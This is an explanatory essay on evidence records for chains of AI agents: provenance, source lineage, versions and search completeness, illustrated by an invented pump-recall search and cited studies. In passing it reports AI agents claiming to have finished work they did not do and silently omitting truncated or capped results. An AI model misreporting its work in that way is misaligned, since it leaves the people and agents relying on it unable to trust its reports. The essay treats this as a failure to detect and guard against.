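# Machine-readable evidence records for chains of AI agents

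## Why a bare conclusion from an AI agent cannot be checked

An AI agent is a large language model that acts through software tools. It runs a search, opens a file or queries a database, reads the result, decides on the next step, and continues until it judges the task finished. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Developers often divide a job among several agents. For example, one collects material, another analyses it and a third writes up the result. Agents form a chain when the output of one is the input of another. The agent that produces an output is upstream, any later agent that relies on it is downstream, and the passing of the output between them is a handoff.

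Some developers use "handoff" more narrowly. In OpenAI's documentation page *Orchestration and handoffs*, a handoff happens only when a specialist agent takes over the conversation. If a managing agent calls a specialist but keeps responsibility for the reply, the specialist counts as a tool. The difference hardly matters for evidence, because in both arrangements one agent builds on another's work.

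An agent usually hands over text, and far less of it than it read. Anthropic's engineers describe subagents (agents that a main agent starts for a subtask) that may go through tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, and then return a summary of often 1,000 to 2,000. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the current documentation for the company's agent-building kit, tool calls and their results stay inside the subagent and only its final message returns to the parent, which may summarise that message again. Models recall information less accurately as the text in front of them grows, so a main agent that had to hold every file its helpers opened would do its own work worse. But the parent never receives the queries, the dates of the documents or the list of things left unopened. When a subagent reaches its limit on turns, the software marks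 the output as partial. The mark does not show how much is missing, and it does not appear when an agent stops because it has decided it has read enough.

Some handoffs preserve more than this. OpenAI's kit for building agents passes the entire conversation history to the receiving agent by default, and developers can filter that history or attach structured metadata to the handoff. They could already use that metadata to send an evidence record with the output, a machine-readable account of what the agent searched and used, in which editions, how much it left unread and what kind of inference it made.

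### The pump

An invented example shows why that metadata matters. Someone asks a chain of three agents whether a certain pump is under an open safety recall. A search agent queries a recall register and gets 120 entries on 6 pages. It reads 4 of the pages (80 entries) and finds nothing about the pump. Its copy of the register is three months old. It also finds three web pages that seem to agree that the pump has no open recall, but all three repeat the same dealer's notice. An analysis agent receives a short summary of this and concludes that there is no open recall. A drafting agent puts the conclusion into a report as a plain sentence: "There is no open safety recall for this pump."

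An agent that had read all 120 entries in that morning's register would have produced the same sentence. The reader cannot tell the two cases apart from the wording, because they differ only in work that the sentence does not describe. The reader could repeat the search, but then the chain would have saved no effort, and without the original query and the date of the copy, the reader could not be sure of repeating the same search.

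### Truth and warrant

The sentence about the pump lacks warrant, which is whatever entitles someone to assert a conclusion on the evidence they hold. It may well be true even so. Perhaps the last 40 entries concern other equipment and the regulator has opened no recall in three months.

Philosophers have long distinguished a belief's truth from its warrant, which they usually call justification. *The Analysis of Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the difference with a coin toss. William believes, on no particular basis, that the coin will land tails. It does, but he did not know it would, because his belief was a lucky guess. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates makes a similar point about a jury that a lawyer has talked into a true belief by sophistry. The jury is the closer parallel to a chain of agents, since jurors must also work from someone else's presentation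 of the evidence. A warranted conclusion can also be false. An agent that reads every entry in a current register and finds no open recall has warrant to report that there is none, even if a clerk forgot to enter one.

The same literature calls a belief "sensitive" if the believer would not have held it had it been false. Suppose the pump did have an open recall, which the regulator entered last month. The search agent would still have read the same 4 pages of the same old copy and very probably found the same three web pages, and the chain would have delivered the same sentence. Sensitivity is one of several conditions proposed for defining knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no definition has won wide acceptance. But sensitivity can be used to check a report that something is absent without settling how to define knowledge.

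The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes a related debate about what a speaker needs in order to assert something properly. Peter Unger observed that "How do you know?" is almost always a fair reply to an assertion, and that a speaker who has no answer will normally seem to be retreating to "I think" or "probably". Timothy Williamson holds that people should assert only what they know. Paul Grice's looser rule is "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." A few philosophers hold that truth alone is enough, but even their view leads to a demand for evidence, because a speaker who aims to say what is true needs some way to find out what is.

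Sanford Goldberg's position, the most directly relevant to chains, is that the standard a speaker must meet depends partly on context, including what the people in the conversation need the information for. Eighty entries out of 120 might be enough for someone idly curious about a second-hand pump, but would not be enough for a hospital. If Goldberg is right, an upstream agent cannot decide for everyone whether its evidence is enough, because it often does not know who will rely on the answer. It can pass on the facts each reader needs to decide.

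### Three faults, three kinds of information

Checking the three agreeing web pages requires retrieval provenance, a record of which sources the agent searched, fetched and used for a claim, by what query and when. A list of addresses would be a start, but the pages would still look like three independent sources. The record also has to trace source lineage, meaning which source copied or cited which, back to the origin, to show that all three pages derive from one dealer's notice.

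Language models do make this mistake. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) had twelve models answer from sets of web pages in 100 scenarios about fictional entities. In each scenario, several pages all trace back to one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. Seven models presented the claim as established in 29% to 96% of the scenarios, while the other five, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so in 5% or fewer. In the six models that erred most, 79% of the overconfident answers explicitly cited agreement among sources. When one page carried an editor's note that the claim came from a single unsupported source, no model presented it as established in more than 4% of cases. The scenarios are artificial, so the rates do not indicate how often agents make the error on the real web. The results do suggest that many models can use information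 about where a claim came from when they are given it, but otherwise fail to work it out or apply it.

In a further experiment, Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly to judge the 100 cases, and it correctly marked 97 as weak or circular. But when the answering step received only GPT-4o's written summary, without the pages, 76 of 100 answers called the claim established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary reduced that number to 3. The model had judged the evidence correctly, but its summary had not conveyed that judgement. This loss is consistent with the drift of claims that other researchers have measured along longer chains. However, the label is only as reliable as the judgement behind it. The smaller GPT-4o-mini spotted just 23 of the 100 weak cases, and attaching its label still left 73 answers overconfident.

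The three-month-old copy of the register shows why version information is needed: the exact edition and date of each document, index, model, prompt and tool involved. Even a full reading of that copy would support only the claim that the register showed no open recall three months ago, not that none is open now. A downstream agent that could see the date might fetch a fresh copy, or at least include the date in its claim.

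Completeness is the share of the required material that the agent examined, here 80 of 120 entries. It matters so much in this example because the claim is negative. A single entry naming the pump would be enough to report a recall, but a report that there is no recall depends on all 120 entries. "I found nothing" leaves out how many entries were checked, so a downstream agent cannot judge how well supported the claim is. The downstream agent also cannot assume that the upstream agent checked them all, because agents sometimes claim to have completed work that they did not do.

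Repairing one of these faults does not repair the others. Four pages of a current register are still four pages out of six.

### Support and influence

An evidence record that simply lists everything that went into a conclusion conflates two relations that *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates. The survey covers 71 works on tracing what agents do, and represents an agent's run as a graph in which nine kinds of relation link documents, claims and tool calls.

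Evidence supports a claim if its content, assumed to be true, makes the claim sufficiently more credible. If someone has fixed in advance how much support is enough, a third party can decide this by reading only the evidence and the claim, whether or not any agent ever opened the document. Whether the evidence influenced an agent depends on what happened during the run, not on whether the content is true. To establish influence, an investigator usually has to remove or alter the evidence, run the agent again and see whether its behaviour changes.

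Wang and colleagues discuss two cases on which annotators of such graphs tend to disagree. In the first, a tool's output changes an agent's final decision but does not justify the agent's claim. The graph should record that the agent received the output and that the decision depended on it, but not that the output supports the claim. In the second, a false item in an agent's stored memory triggers an action. The graph should show that the item caused the action, but this does not make the item evidence for anything. When somebody discovers the error, further links mark the item as contradicted and the claims that relied on it as no longer usable.

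Evidence can also support a conclusion without having helped produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ingrid, who ignores excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous and comes to believe it because a black cat crossed the street. In the invented pump example, a complete and current register with no entry for the pump would support "no open recall" about as well as anything could, but the search agent never read one, so no such register shaped the conclusion. The three web pages did shape it if the analysis agent would have hedged without them.

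Support, as Wang and colleagues define it, links one piece of evidence to one claim. In the pump example, each of the three web pages, taken at face value, supports "no open recall", and a checker who compared them with the claim one at a time could pass all three. The checker would find their common origin only by looking at how the pages relate to each other. A record therefore needs lineage as well as support links.

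Wang and colleagues built their survey from 15 seed works, following citations backward and forward and screening candidates by title and abstract, then by full text. No independent second coder checked their judgements, 17 of the 71 works are preprints, and they call the collection curated rather than exhaustive. They report three gaps. Existing systems combine fine-grained provenance with several uses, such as verification, audit and recovery, only to a limited extent. No benchmark in their catalogue tests the complete provenance chain. Developers seldom report protecting their traces against later tampering. The first finding has the weakest support because the table behind it lists only each system's main purpose.

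### What an evidence record is not

A transcript of everything the agent did differs from an evidence record, even when the downstream agent receives the whole transcript. According to Wang and colleagues, logs record what happened, and a log can show that an agent retrieved a page without showing which passage supported which claim. More detailed logging does not help, because whether a passage supports a claim is a judgement about content, which no level of logging captures. In the pump example, a full transcript would probably include, somewhere in the search output, the fact that the results ran to 6 pages. An evidence record has a field for this information, whereas a drafting agent working from the transcript would have to notice it, count the pages the search agent opened and see why the difference mattered.

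The record also differs from an explanation written for people. An agent's stated reasons are more text from the model, not an observation of the computation that produced the answer. A model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored memory that it never mentions. Wang and colleagues therefore rank links that an agent declares about itself as the weakest kind, below links that the surrounding software logs as they happen. A program can also compare "80 of 120 entries" with a threshold, but it has nothing definite to test in a fluent explanation.

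Finally, a record does not prove that the conclusion is true. A register can be wrong, and an agent can misread an entry it opened. Attestation, a signed statement that others can check for alteration, can show that nobody edited the record afterwards, but it does not correct a mistaken judgement about whether the evidence supports the conclusion. An accurate record of the invented search would not settle the question of the recall. However, the drafting agent could see from it that 40 entries remained unread and that the register had had three months to change, and could send the search agent back.

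## Choosing what the record must contain

The contents of an evidence record should depend on the claim it accompanies. "Entry 12 of the register concerns a valve" needs little more than the entry number and the edition of the register, because anyone can look it up, but "There is no open safety recall for this pump" needs far more. A developer who starts by logging whatever the software makes easy to log can collect megabytes of data and still omit the deciding fact, such as that the search agent in the invented pump example never read 40 of the entries.

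### A test for sufficiency

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, offer a test that a developer can apply to a list of fields before any agent runs. Let $\tau$ stand for a complete execution: everything that happened in a run, including what nobody wrote down. Let $c(\tau)$ be the true answer to claim $c$ in that execution, and $\phi_E(\tau)$ the record that remains if the software keeps only the fields in the set $E$. The fields are sufficient for the claim if and only if every pair of possible executions, $\tau$ and $\tau'$, meets this condition:

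$$c(\tau) \neq c(\tau') \;\Rightarrow\; \phi_E(\tau) \neq \phi_E(\tau')$$

If the claim is true of one possible execution and false of another, the two must leave different records. Otherwise, someone who has only the record cannot tell which one took place.

Suppose the pump record has two fields, the name of the register and the number of matches, and the claim is that the agent's copy of the register lists no open recall for the pump. Suppose also that the agent never misreads an entry it opens. In one run, the agent reads all 120 entries and finds no match. In a second run, it reads only 80 entries and finds no match, but it doesn't read entry 97, which lists an open recall for the pump. Both runs produce the record "recall register, 0 matches", but the claim is true only in the first run, so the two fields are not sufficient.

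A third field for the number of entries read would distinguish these two runs. A record of "120 of 120 read, 0 matches" would establish the claim, but "80 of 120 read, 0 matches" would leave open whether an unread entry, such as entry 97, contains a recall. The incomplete record would still establish that none of the 80 entries read named the pump, and the analysis agent could have claimed that instead.

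Zhu and Chang define sufficiency by what happened in the execution, not by what a checking program returns. Otherwise a checker that always declined to answer would make an empty record sufficient. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that when the test fails, because two possible histories leave the same records and the claim holds in only one of them, a checker that is never wrong must return "undecidable". It gives the same verdict in both histories, so either "supported" or "contradicted" would be wrong in one of them.

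Zhao illustrates this with a hypothetical case. A firm's policy requires a person to approve certain emails before its agent sends them. For one email, the agent's log records no approval, and the server that stores approvals has lost its log for that hour. An auditor would be wrong to report a violation, since the approval may have existed. A missing field leaves a claim unresolved rather than false.

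Zhu and Chang exclude external truth from their system, so a record can establish what a given edition of the register listed but not whether the register was right.

### What happened when Zhu and Chang applied the test

Zhu and Chang built their record format for evaluations of AI agents, using a simulated market in which buyers and sellers negotiate over hotel offers. They listed 12 claims that someone might make about such an experiment. Eight concern single transactions, such as whether a sale went through, how much the seller earned and how much the buyer gained. The other four concern the experiment as a whole, such as whether the groups being compared differed only in the thing under test.

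They then asked how many of the 12 claims each kind of evidence determines. Outcome figures, transcripts with outcomes, and generic signed receipts each determined none. A receipt for each transaction, with its private part opened to the checker, determined 6. The full record, which adds the design of the experiment and the versions of its components, determined all 12.

A claim about a buyer's gain helps explain the zero for transcripts. The gain is what the offer is worth to the buyer, minus the price, minus what the buyer could have gained elsewhere. In an invented example, two buyers who value a room at 130 and 90 could hold the same conversation and each pay 100. If neither has an alternative, the first gains 30 and the second loses 10. Their transcripts are identical, and signing them would protect the text but not add the missing valuations. Storing a reported gain beside the transcript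 would not help a checker either, because the checker could not recompute it.

Zhu and Chang chose the claims, the format and the alternatives, and they describe their format as sufficient by construction for those claims, so these scores do not measure how often evidence fails in practice. They also divided the record into 13 groups of fields and removed each group in turn. Every removal left at least one claim undetermined, so no group was redundant, but a smaller record with different groupings might still exist.

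The table of dependencies is perhaps more useful to a designer than the totals. Checking whether a sale went through requires 4 of the 13 groups, while accounting completely for the experiment requires 10. Only one of the 12 claims depends on the ordered trace of the conversation, which many developers would log first.

The checking program recomputed every transaction figure exactly in 1,392 records from earlier experiments, 600 of them from scripted runs, beginning at the point where each run became repeatable. It uses the model's text on file rather than regenerating it. Its verdicts matched those of an earlier manual audit in all five cases the audit had labelled. It gave the expected result on 11 planted faults and raised no false alarm on 8 harmless changes.

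None of this reveals a missing record. An experimenter could delete every unfavourable run, and each remaining receipt would still be sufficient on its own. Zhu and Chang therefore ran a separate experiment in which they signed a list of 30 assignments (15 buyer profiles, each with and without guardrails on the agent) before the model started work. With all 30 receipts, the program confirmed full coverage. When they withheld the last receipt, the other 29 still formed an unbroken signed chain, so only the list exposed the gap. The program returned "inconclusive" for coverage and blocked descriptive reporting of the results. When they instead withheld the private data behind the receipts, coverage still passed but all eight transaction claims became inconclusive, as they had predicted.

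Writing a receipt added only 0.021% to the time the model spent generating text, and each transaction took up 9.9 KB. These figures don't include the overhead of a downstream model reading the record.

The experiment used one simulated market, one main family of small models and faults that the researchers designed. A single operator held all the local keys, so no independent party vouched for the list of assignments, and a transaction missing from the list would have gone undetected. When Zhu and Chang asked a language model to predict the program's verdicts from the specification, only 3 of 11 predictions matched, which suggests that the specification may also be hard to follow, although this test was a rerun that departed from their planned procedure. The larger obstacle to applying the results to a research chain is that most of the 12 claims can be calculated from known inputs, whereas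 a claim like "no open recall" depends on a search of material that the agent did not create and may not be able to count.

### Claim, source and search

The record should begin with the exact text of the claim, because it covers only that wording. If a drafting agent changes "no recall in the entries read" to "there is no recall", the old record does not cover the new sentence. The record should then state the claim's type. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a format for recording agents' reasoning in which a claim must have a type before anyone tests it, since a prediction, a definition and a causal claim have to meet different standards. The paper presents the format as a design and reports no performance results.

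For each source, the record needs an identifier, a locator and a content hash. The locator is the page, entry or sentence that bears on the claim. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the content, so it changes if the content changes. It matters most for web pages, where the text can change while the address stays the same, but it is useful only to someone who has a copy to compare.

A locator can be precise and still point to the wrong passage. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a way to check this by giving a model only the cited passage and seeing whether it produces the same answer. About half of the provenance that language models wrote failed this check, and a person who wanted to verify those answers would have had to read the whole document. The check can also help shorten a record by deleting evidence one sentence at a time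 for as long as the answer stays the same. However, it can pass a wrong answer, because a model that misread a passage once may misread it again.

The query and the time of retrieval let someone repeat the search. The record should also state how the agent obtained the source. The blog post *Designing a Reasoning Ledger Record* gives the example of an agent that uses version 7 of a security policy. The agent may have fetched it from the policy server, read it from a five-minute-old cache or carried it over from earlier in the session. The entry is "version 7" in all three cases, but what the agent could have known about a newer version differs. Recording the method lets a later reader distinguish an agent that checked and received stale data from one that never checked. Even then, the record can't reveal a version 8 that the system never received.

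In the pump example, the examined set has 80 entries and the expected set has 120. The record should give the unit and explain where the expected number came from, since the register may display a total but the web does not. Estimating completeness when nobody knows the total is a separate problem.

### Versions and dates

Version information measurably affects whether a machine can answer questions about a document. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 869 questions about software documentation and release notes in 882 versions. One question was about the default value of a setting in version 2.0 of a programming library. The setting first appeared in 2.1, but ordinary search, which ranks passages by similarity to the question, puts the pages for later versions at the top. With one of the models tested, 40.5% of answers were correct using ordinary search,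 compared with 85.5% using a plain filter for the right document and version. The study measured question answering, not the checking of records, but a checker whose record names the manual and omits the version has much the same problem as the ordinary search system.

The record needs both a version number and a date, because a date alone may not identify the version. Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day, and the documentation for 3.6.15 is newer than that for 3.8.10.

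Some claims need evidence from two versions of a document. For example, we can infer that a feature "first appeared in 3.13" if the 3.13 documentation includes it and the 3.12 documentation doesn't, though often neither document states this. A record that cites only the 3.13 page shows only that the feature existed by then. If the archive is missing versions between the last one without the feature and the first one with it, the record can only support a range of versions in which the feature could have first appeared.

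The index, model, prompt and tool also need version numbers. A search index may be older than the documents it covers, and a model or prompt may change between two runs that someone later compares. In one of the experiments that Zhu and Chang re-examined, for example, the two groups had used different formats for offers, so the checking program marked the comparison invalid even though it could recompute every figure. Version numbers also let an investigator who discovers a faulty tool find every conclusion that relied on it.

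Publication date, retrieval date and validity period are easy to confuse. The first is when the source appeared, the second is when the agent obtained it, and the third is the period in which the fact holds. In the pump example, the agent might retrieve the register on 5 December in an edition published on 5 September (both dates are invented). If the record gave only the retrieval date, the evidence would look up to date, although that edition can't support any claim about the period after 5 September.

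*Time and Space* (2026), which describes a memory system for personal assistants, uses two questions to show why a single timestamp is not enough. The answer to "Did I know about the trip before I paid for it?" depends on when the system learned of the trip. Whether the trip was still planned on 27 January depends on the period for which the plan held, so a system that stores one date for both will mix up the answers.

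The downstream model needs to receive the stored dates. Rajah (2026), in *post-graph-rag*, gave models the same stored facts with and without their validity periods and compared the answers. Including the periods raised average accuracy across four models from 0.496 to 0.881 on 133 questions about the order of events or the time between them. Accuracy changed much less on questions that a single conversation could answer, most of which didn't require dates. Rajah's system treats a fact with no stated period as always valid. That may be reasonable for a chat history, but it would be dangerous for a recall register, because an old "no recall" entry would never expire.

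### Inference, assumptions and confidence

The record should state how the agent got from the source to the claim. *GenProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses three labels: quotation, compression (a summary of what the source states) and inference (a conclusion that the source supports without stating). *VisProve* (2026) applies the same labels to scientific documents and counts calculation and comparison as inference. For an evidence record, it is better to give calculation its own label, because a program can redo a sum from its inputs and formula, whereas checking a claim such as "the two firms appear to share an owner" requires judgement.

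Models do not yet assign such labels reliably. Wei and colleagues tested whether 14 models could identify the correct document, sentence and label together. The best scored 44.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong links, and a model they trained for the task scored 51.2. Quotation was the easiest label to assign, and inference was substantially harder. Newer models may do better, but the labels are weakest for inferences, where readers need them most, because a quotation is easy to verify without a label.

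Assumptions are what must be true, beyond the evidence, for the claim to follow. In the pump example, they include that the pump does not appear in the last 40 entries. Contrary evidence needs its own field, because a record that lists only supporting sources reads like a justification written afterwards. *Designing a Reasoning Ledger Record* recommends keeping the options the agent explicitly considered and rejected, the evidence against the chosen one and the questions left open, without trying to reconstruct the model's private deliberation. An entry of "none found" should specify where the agent looked.

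Confidence is the field most likely to mislead. A score of 0.9 is calibrated if about 90% of the claims that receive it are true, but calibration applies only to a particular set of cases. The record therefore has to include which cases were used to test the score. Chang and Chang illustrate this with a hypothetical flood rescue. A forecasting model gives a plan to send a boat through a channel a 0.92 chance of success, but other readings show that conditions are outside the range in which the forecast is reliable. The boat waits, and a drone finds debris blocking the channel. If nobody has tested the score on similar cases, the record should omit it.

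### Which claims need which fields

For every claim, the record must contain the claim's text and type, its sources with their versions, and the time of retrieval. The table lists what else the record must contain for each type of claim. The examples are invented.

| Claim type | Example | Further fields |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | The maker wrote, "Stop using the pump." | Locator, exact wording, content hash |
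| Number | The maker sold 4,200 pumps in 2025. | Locator for each input, unit, period, definition; formula and tool version if the agent calculated it |
| Comparison | Pump A fails more often than pump B. | The fields for a number on both sides; evidence that both sides used the same definition, period and method |
| "None exists" | There is no open recall for the pump. | Query, expected set, examined set, rule for what counts as a match, date up to which the claim holds |
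| Causal claim | A faulty seal caused the leaks. | The fields for a comparison; whether anyone intervened or only observed; assumptions, rival explanations, contrary evidence |

A single entry can establish that something exists, but establishing that it doesn't requires far more evidence. Zhao finds the same asymmetry in claims that an agent always follows a policy. One proven violation can contradict such a claim, but supporting it requires evidence that would have exposed any violation.

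Causal claims need the most information. Chang and Chang add fields for whether the claim concerns an association, the effect of an intervention or what would have happened otherwise. Further fields hold the assumed causal diagram and whether the evidence can identify the effect. If it cannot, the record gives the range within which the effect may lie. The record also needs the spread of repeated runs. In one of the hotel experiments, the estimated effect of a guardrail was 37.6, but the 95% interval ran from -34.2 to 109.3, and Zhu and Chang's program did not confirm that the result was stable.

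### A filled record

Here is a short record for the pump, with every name, date and figure invented. The notation is one of several that would serve.

```yaml
claim:
  text: There is no open safety recall for pump P-100.
  type: none_exists
sources:
  - name: national recall register
    locator: pages 1-4, entries 1-80
    content_hash: sha256:7c1e...
    edition: 2026-09-05
    retrieved: 2026-12-05T09:12Z
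    obtained_from: cached copy
  - name: three web pages (addresses and hashes cut here)
    retrieved: 2026-12-05T09:15Z
    derived_from: one dealer's notice
search:
  query: category = pumps, status = open
  expected: 120 entries (total shown by the register)
  examined: 80 entries
  match_rule: model number P-100
  matches: 0
versions:
  model: model-x 4.1
  prompt: recall-search 12
  tool: register-client 2.3
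  index: 2026-09-05
inference: inferred from the absence of a match
assumptions:
  - entries 81-120 do not name the pump
  - no recall opened after 2026-09-05
contrary_evidence: none in the 80 entries or the web pages
```

The record is accurate, but it does not support the claim without the two assumptions. It would support a narrower claim: "The first 80 of 120 entries in the 5 September edition name no recall for P-100." The record has no confidence field because nobody in the example has tested a confidence score against similar searches.

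### A minimal record or a full one

The strongest evidence against demanding every field comes from *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a study of records for disputed decisions, such as which label to give an item in a dataset. Brandes uses "sufficient" more broadly, to describe a true record that lets a reader explain a decision, see its limits, re-derive it and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from those uses and justifies each by imagining a record that answers only the other nine and asking what the reader could no longer do. Many lists of fields omit two of these questions: what the decision does not establish, and what must stay true for it to hold.

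Brandes then examined how little a record can contain and still pass the automatic format check. The check accepted a record in which all 19 fields that carry the answers were empty. Further checks can catch empty fields but not filler text. The format's own five example records had passed every check even though they all used the same stock text about how to challenge a decision, whether the decision concerned a data label or a piece of software.

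Real forms have the same problem. Brandes looked at 25 published statements in which online platforms explained restrictions on content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The form has a field for why the item broke the rule, but 18 of the statements gave no reason in free text. One platform entered the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements before Brandes checked the coding, but the results support Brandes's warning that requiring a field gets it filled in without ensuring that the entry answers the question.

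Some information cannot be recovered later, because web pages change, caches expire and providers retire models. An upstream agent also cannot foresee every claim that someone will build on its work. For example, the four groups of fields that show whether a hotel sale went through would not be enough to work out what the seller earned, because that also depends on the seller's costs and the scoring program.

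These arguments concern different stages, and a system can satisfy both by keeping more than it sends. In the hotel example, each transaction's receipt has a public part of about 2.6 KB and an encrypted part of 6.2 KB that only an auditor can open. The split also protects private data, such as what a buyer was willing to pay. For a research chain, the part that is sent could hold the common fields, the fields the table lists for the type of claim, and a reference to stored copies of everything the agent read. *Designing a Reasoning Ledger Record* adds that contrary evidence and open questions, optional for minor decisions, should become compulsory as the stakes rise.

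According to the same post, an empty optional field is worse than an absent one. That rule needs an exception for fields that record completeness, such as the expected number of entries. If that number is missing, a downstream agent cannot tell whether no total exists or the upstream agent failed to note it. The short entry "Unknown: the site shows no total" rules out the second possibility.

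## Stating how complete the search was

Most fields in an evidence record describe something that happened, such as a query the agent sent, a page it opened or the version of a tool it used. Completeness also depends on what the agent missed, but an unread page creates no entry of its own. Detecting one requires a list, or at least a count, of what the agent should have read. Similarly, Zhu and Chang could detect a withheld receipt only because they had signed a list of assignments beforehand. A recall register or a folder of files provides such a count, but an agent searching the open web can only estimate how much it missed.

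### Material that can be counted

For a known set, completeness (also called coverage) is the number of items examined divided by the number expected. For the invented pump search, this is 80/120, or 67%. It is harder to decide what counts as examined. For example, if the register displays the titles of all 120 entries on one screen, it is unclear whether an agent that loaded the screen has examined all 120 entries.

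*Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) describes a system in which a language model acts as a judge. The judge reads the recording of a coding agent's run and decides whether the agent used the notes that a memory system gave it. A program checks how much the judge has read before accepting the verdict. It counts only text that the reading tool returned and that is still in the judge's context. It does not count search excerpts, failed reads, omitted passages or text that the software removed because the context was full. Partial reads of the same file add up, but reading an index does not count as reading the files it lists.

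What the judge must read also depends on its verdict. Before reporting that a note had no influence, it must read every step in which the agent could have acted on that note. Otherwise, the program accepts only "undetermined". The same rule applies to a claim that no recall exists. These checks show that the judge had the text, but they don't test whether it understood it, and Xu and colleagues have not measured how often its verdicts match people's.

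By these rules the search agent examined 80 entries. Suppose the register contains exactly one open recall for the pump, and it is equally likely to be any of the 120 entries. The agent then misses it with probability 40/120, or one time in three. That is the chance of missing a recall that exists, which differs from the chance that one exists. If a reader had put the chance of a listed recall at 30% before the search (another invented figure), 80 entries without a match would lower it to 12.5%:

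$$\frac{0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{3}}{0.3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.7} = 0.125$$

A reader who started at 2% would end below 1%. Both can use the same record, provided it gives them the counts.

The assumption that every entry is equally likely often fails. If the register lists the oldest entries first, a recent recall would be on the two unread pages. If it lists the newest first, those pages matter much less for a pump that went on sale last year. The record should therefore identify the unread entries and give the sort order as well as the total.

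### Losses that look like success

Either number in the fraction can be wrong without any error message. The expected number, 120, is the number of entries that matched the query, and a service can process a query incorrectly. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial people-search service that returned 28,417 people for the seniority level "vp" and none for "vice_president", and reported success both times. The service also ignored a badly formatted filter for company size and returned the same 160,884 people as with no filter.

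Li and colleagues then gave twelve models ordinary tasks that involved such services. The models noticed the silent failures in 12% of cases, and in 41% they told the user that something did not exist when it did. Models failed on all 88 attempts when the tool's description gave only examples of the permitted values. Listing every value in the machine-readable part of the description reduced failures to 0 of 89 attempts. Where the service offers no such list, the record should contain the query exactly as the agent sent it. A control query, such as a search for a different pump with a known recall, would also help. If that search also returns nothing, the query is probably at fault.

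Services also cap their results. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited 15 scientific databases that agents reach through a common toolkit and confirmed 91 failures that produced no warning. These failures most often affected completeness. For example, a service may return the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the agent then describes those 1,000 as "the records". The agent generally disclosed open errors, such as a refused login, but often failed to mention that a limit might have cut its results. Singh and colleagues chose databases whose documentation already suggested faults, so their counts do not show how common the problem is elsewhere.

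Software between the tool and the model can shorten a complete reply before the model receives it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) reports on a deployed agent whose software cut tool results at 6,000 characters. Over 720 runs, it shortened 3,827 of 11,189 results. Among 742 calls with shortened results, the model received one field 99.3% of the time and another only 4.7% of the time. A record built from the tool's replies would wrongly show that the agent received all of that text, so the record has to count only what the model received.

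Telling the model that output was cut gives it a chance to recover. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) describes software that saves the whole output to a file and shows the model the beginning, the end, and a notice with the full size and the file's location. In the coding runs that *TurnCost* (2026) examined, agents narrowed their query after 76.9% of cuts that came with advice, but after only 44.0% of cuts with a bare marker. The size of the difference is uncertain because only 50 cuts had the bare marker and the comparison was not randomized.

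Failed page requests are easy to miss because many are labelled as successes. A web server sends a status code with each reply, and 200 means the request succeeded. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested 7,293 pages with a simple download program. About 60% returned 200, but by automatic labelling 20.9% of those replies lacked the page's main content. They held a test for robots, an error notice or an empty frame that a browser would have filled in. A further 21.5% of the pages returned an explicit refusal. Under half of the pages therefore returned usable content to the program. A full browser got through some of the blocks, and the rates would differ if the requests came from another location.

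An agent that counts such a reply as a page it has read can overstate its coverage and also reach a false conclusion. Zhang checked whether web pages still supported the claims that cited them. Support seemed to have disappeared in 21.9% of cases when every reply with status 200 counted as the page, but in only 5.8% after unusable replies were excluded. Three simple checks together caught 86% of the unusable replies and wrongly flagged about 6% of the usable ones. They looked for very short text, a redirect to the homepage, and close similarity to what the site returns for an address that doesn't exist.

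When a published article is behind a paywall, an agent may read a free preprint instead. This can be sensible, but the two versions may differ. *AgentHeal* (2026), which tests how web agents cope with blocked sources, therefore distinguishes reports that disclose the substitution from those that don't.

| What happened | What the record should hold | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Software cut a tool's result | Amount the model received, full size, location of the saved copy | Only the part received counts |
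| Service capped the results | The cap, the number returned, the total if the service gives one | Unreturned items stay in the expected set |
| Service may have misread the query | Exact query, result of a control query | Expected number is unreliable until checked |
| Paywall or login | The item, the barrier, any substitute version | Item counts as unread; the substitute is a separate source |
| Page request failed or returned no content | Kind of failure, time, number of attempts | Item counts as unread |

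### How much agents find on the open web

When nobody can count the relevant material, researchers test agents on topics for which experts have compiled a list, and measure recall, the share of the listed items that the agent finds. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, used 102 articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern. Five AI tools searched for them in July and August 2026. The best found 42 and the worst 7, and 45 articles were not on any tool's list. One tool reported 35 articles but named only 16, so nobody could check the other 19.

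Limited access to articles explained much of the shortfall. After the researchers logged in to a university library, one agent went from 42 articles to 82 and another from 15 to 79. Subscriptions account for only part of this gain, because the login also got the agents past some blocks on automated visitors. One publisher's website blocked one of the agents even from articles that anyone can read for free. Al Kalbani and colleagues tested a single topic and ran each tool once.

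An agent's recall can vary widely between runs. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), each agent searched five times for the papers behind an expert's reference list. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.8, found about half of them on average, but its recall ranged from 37% to 74% with the same prompt. Recall was lower in *TaxoBench* (2026), where the best of seven agents found 20.92% of the papers cited by experts, and the best of three newer agents, tested later, found 25.14%.

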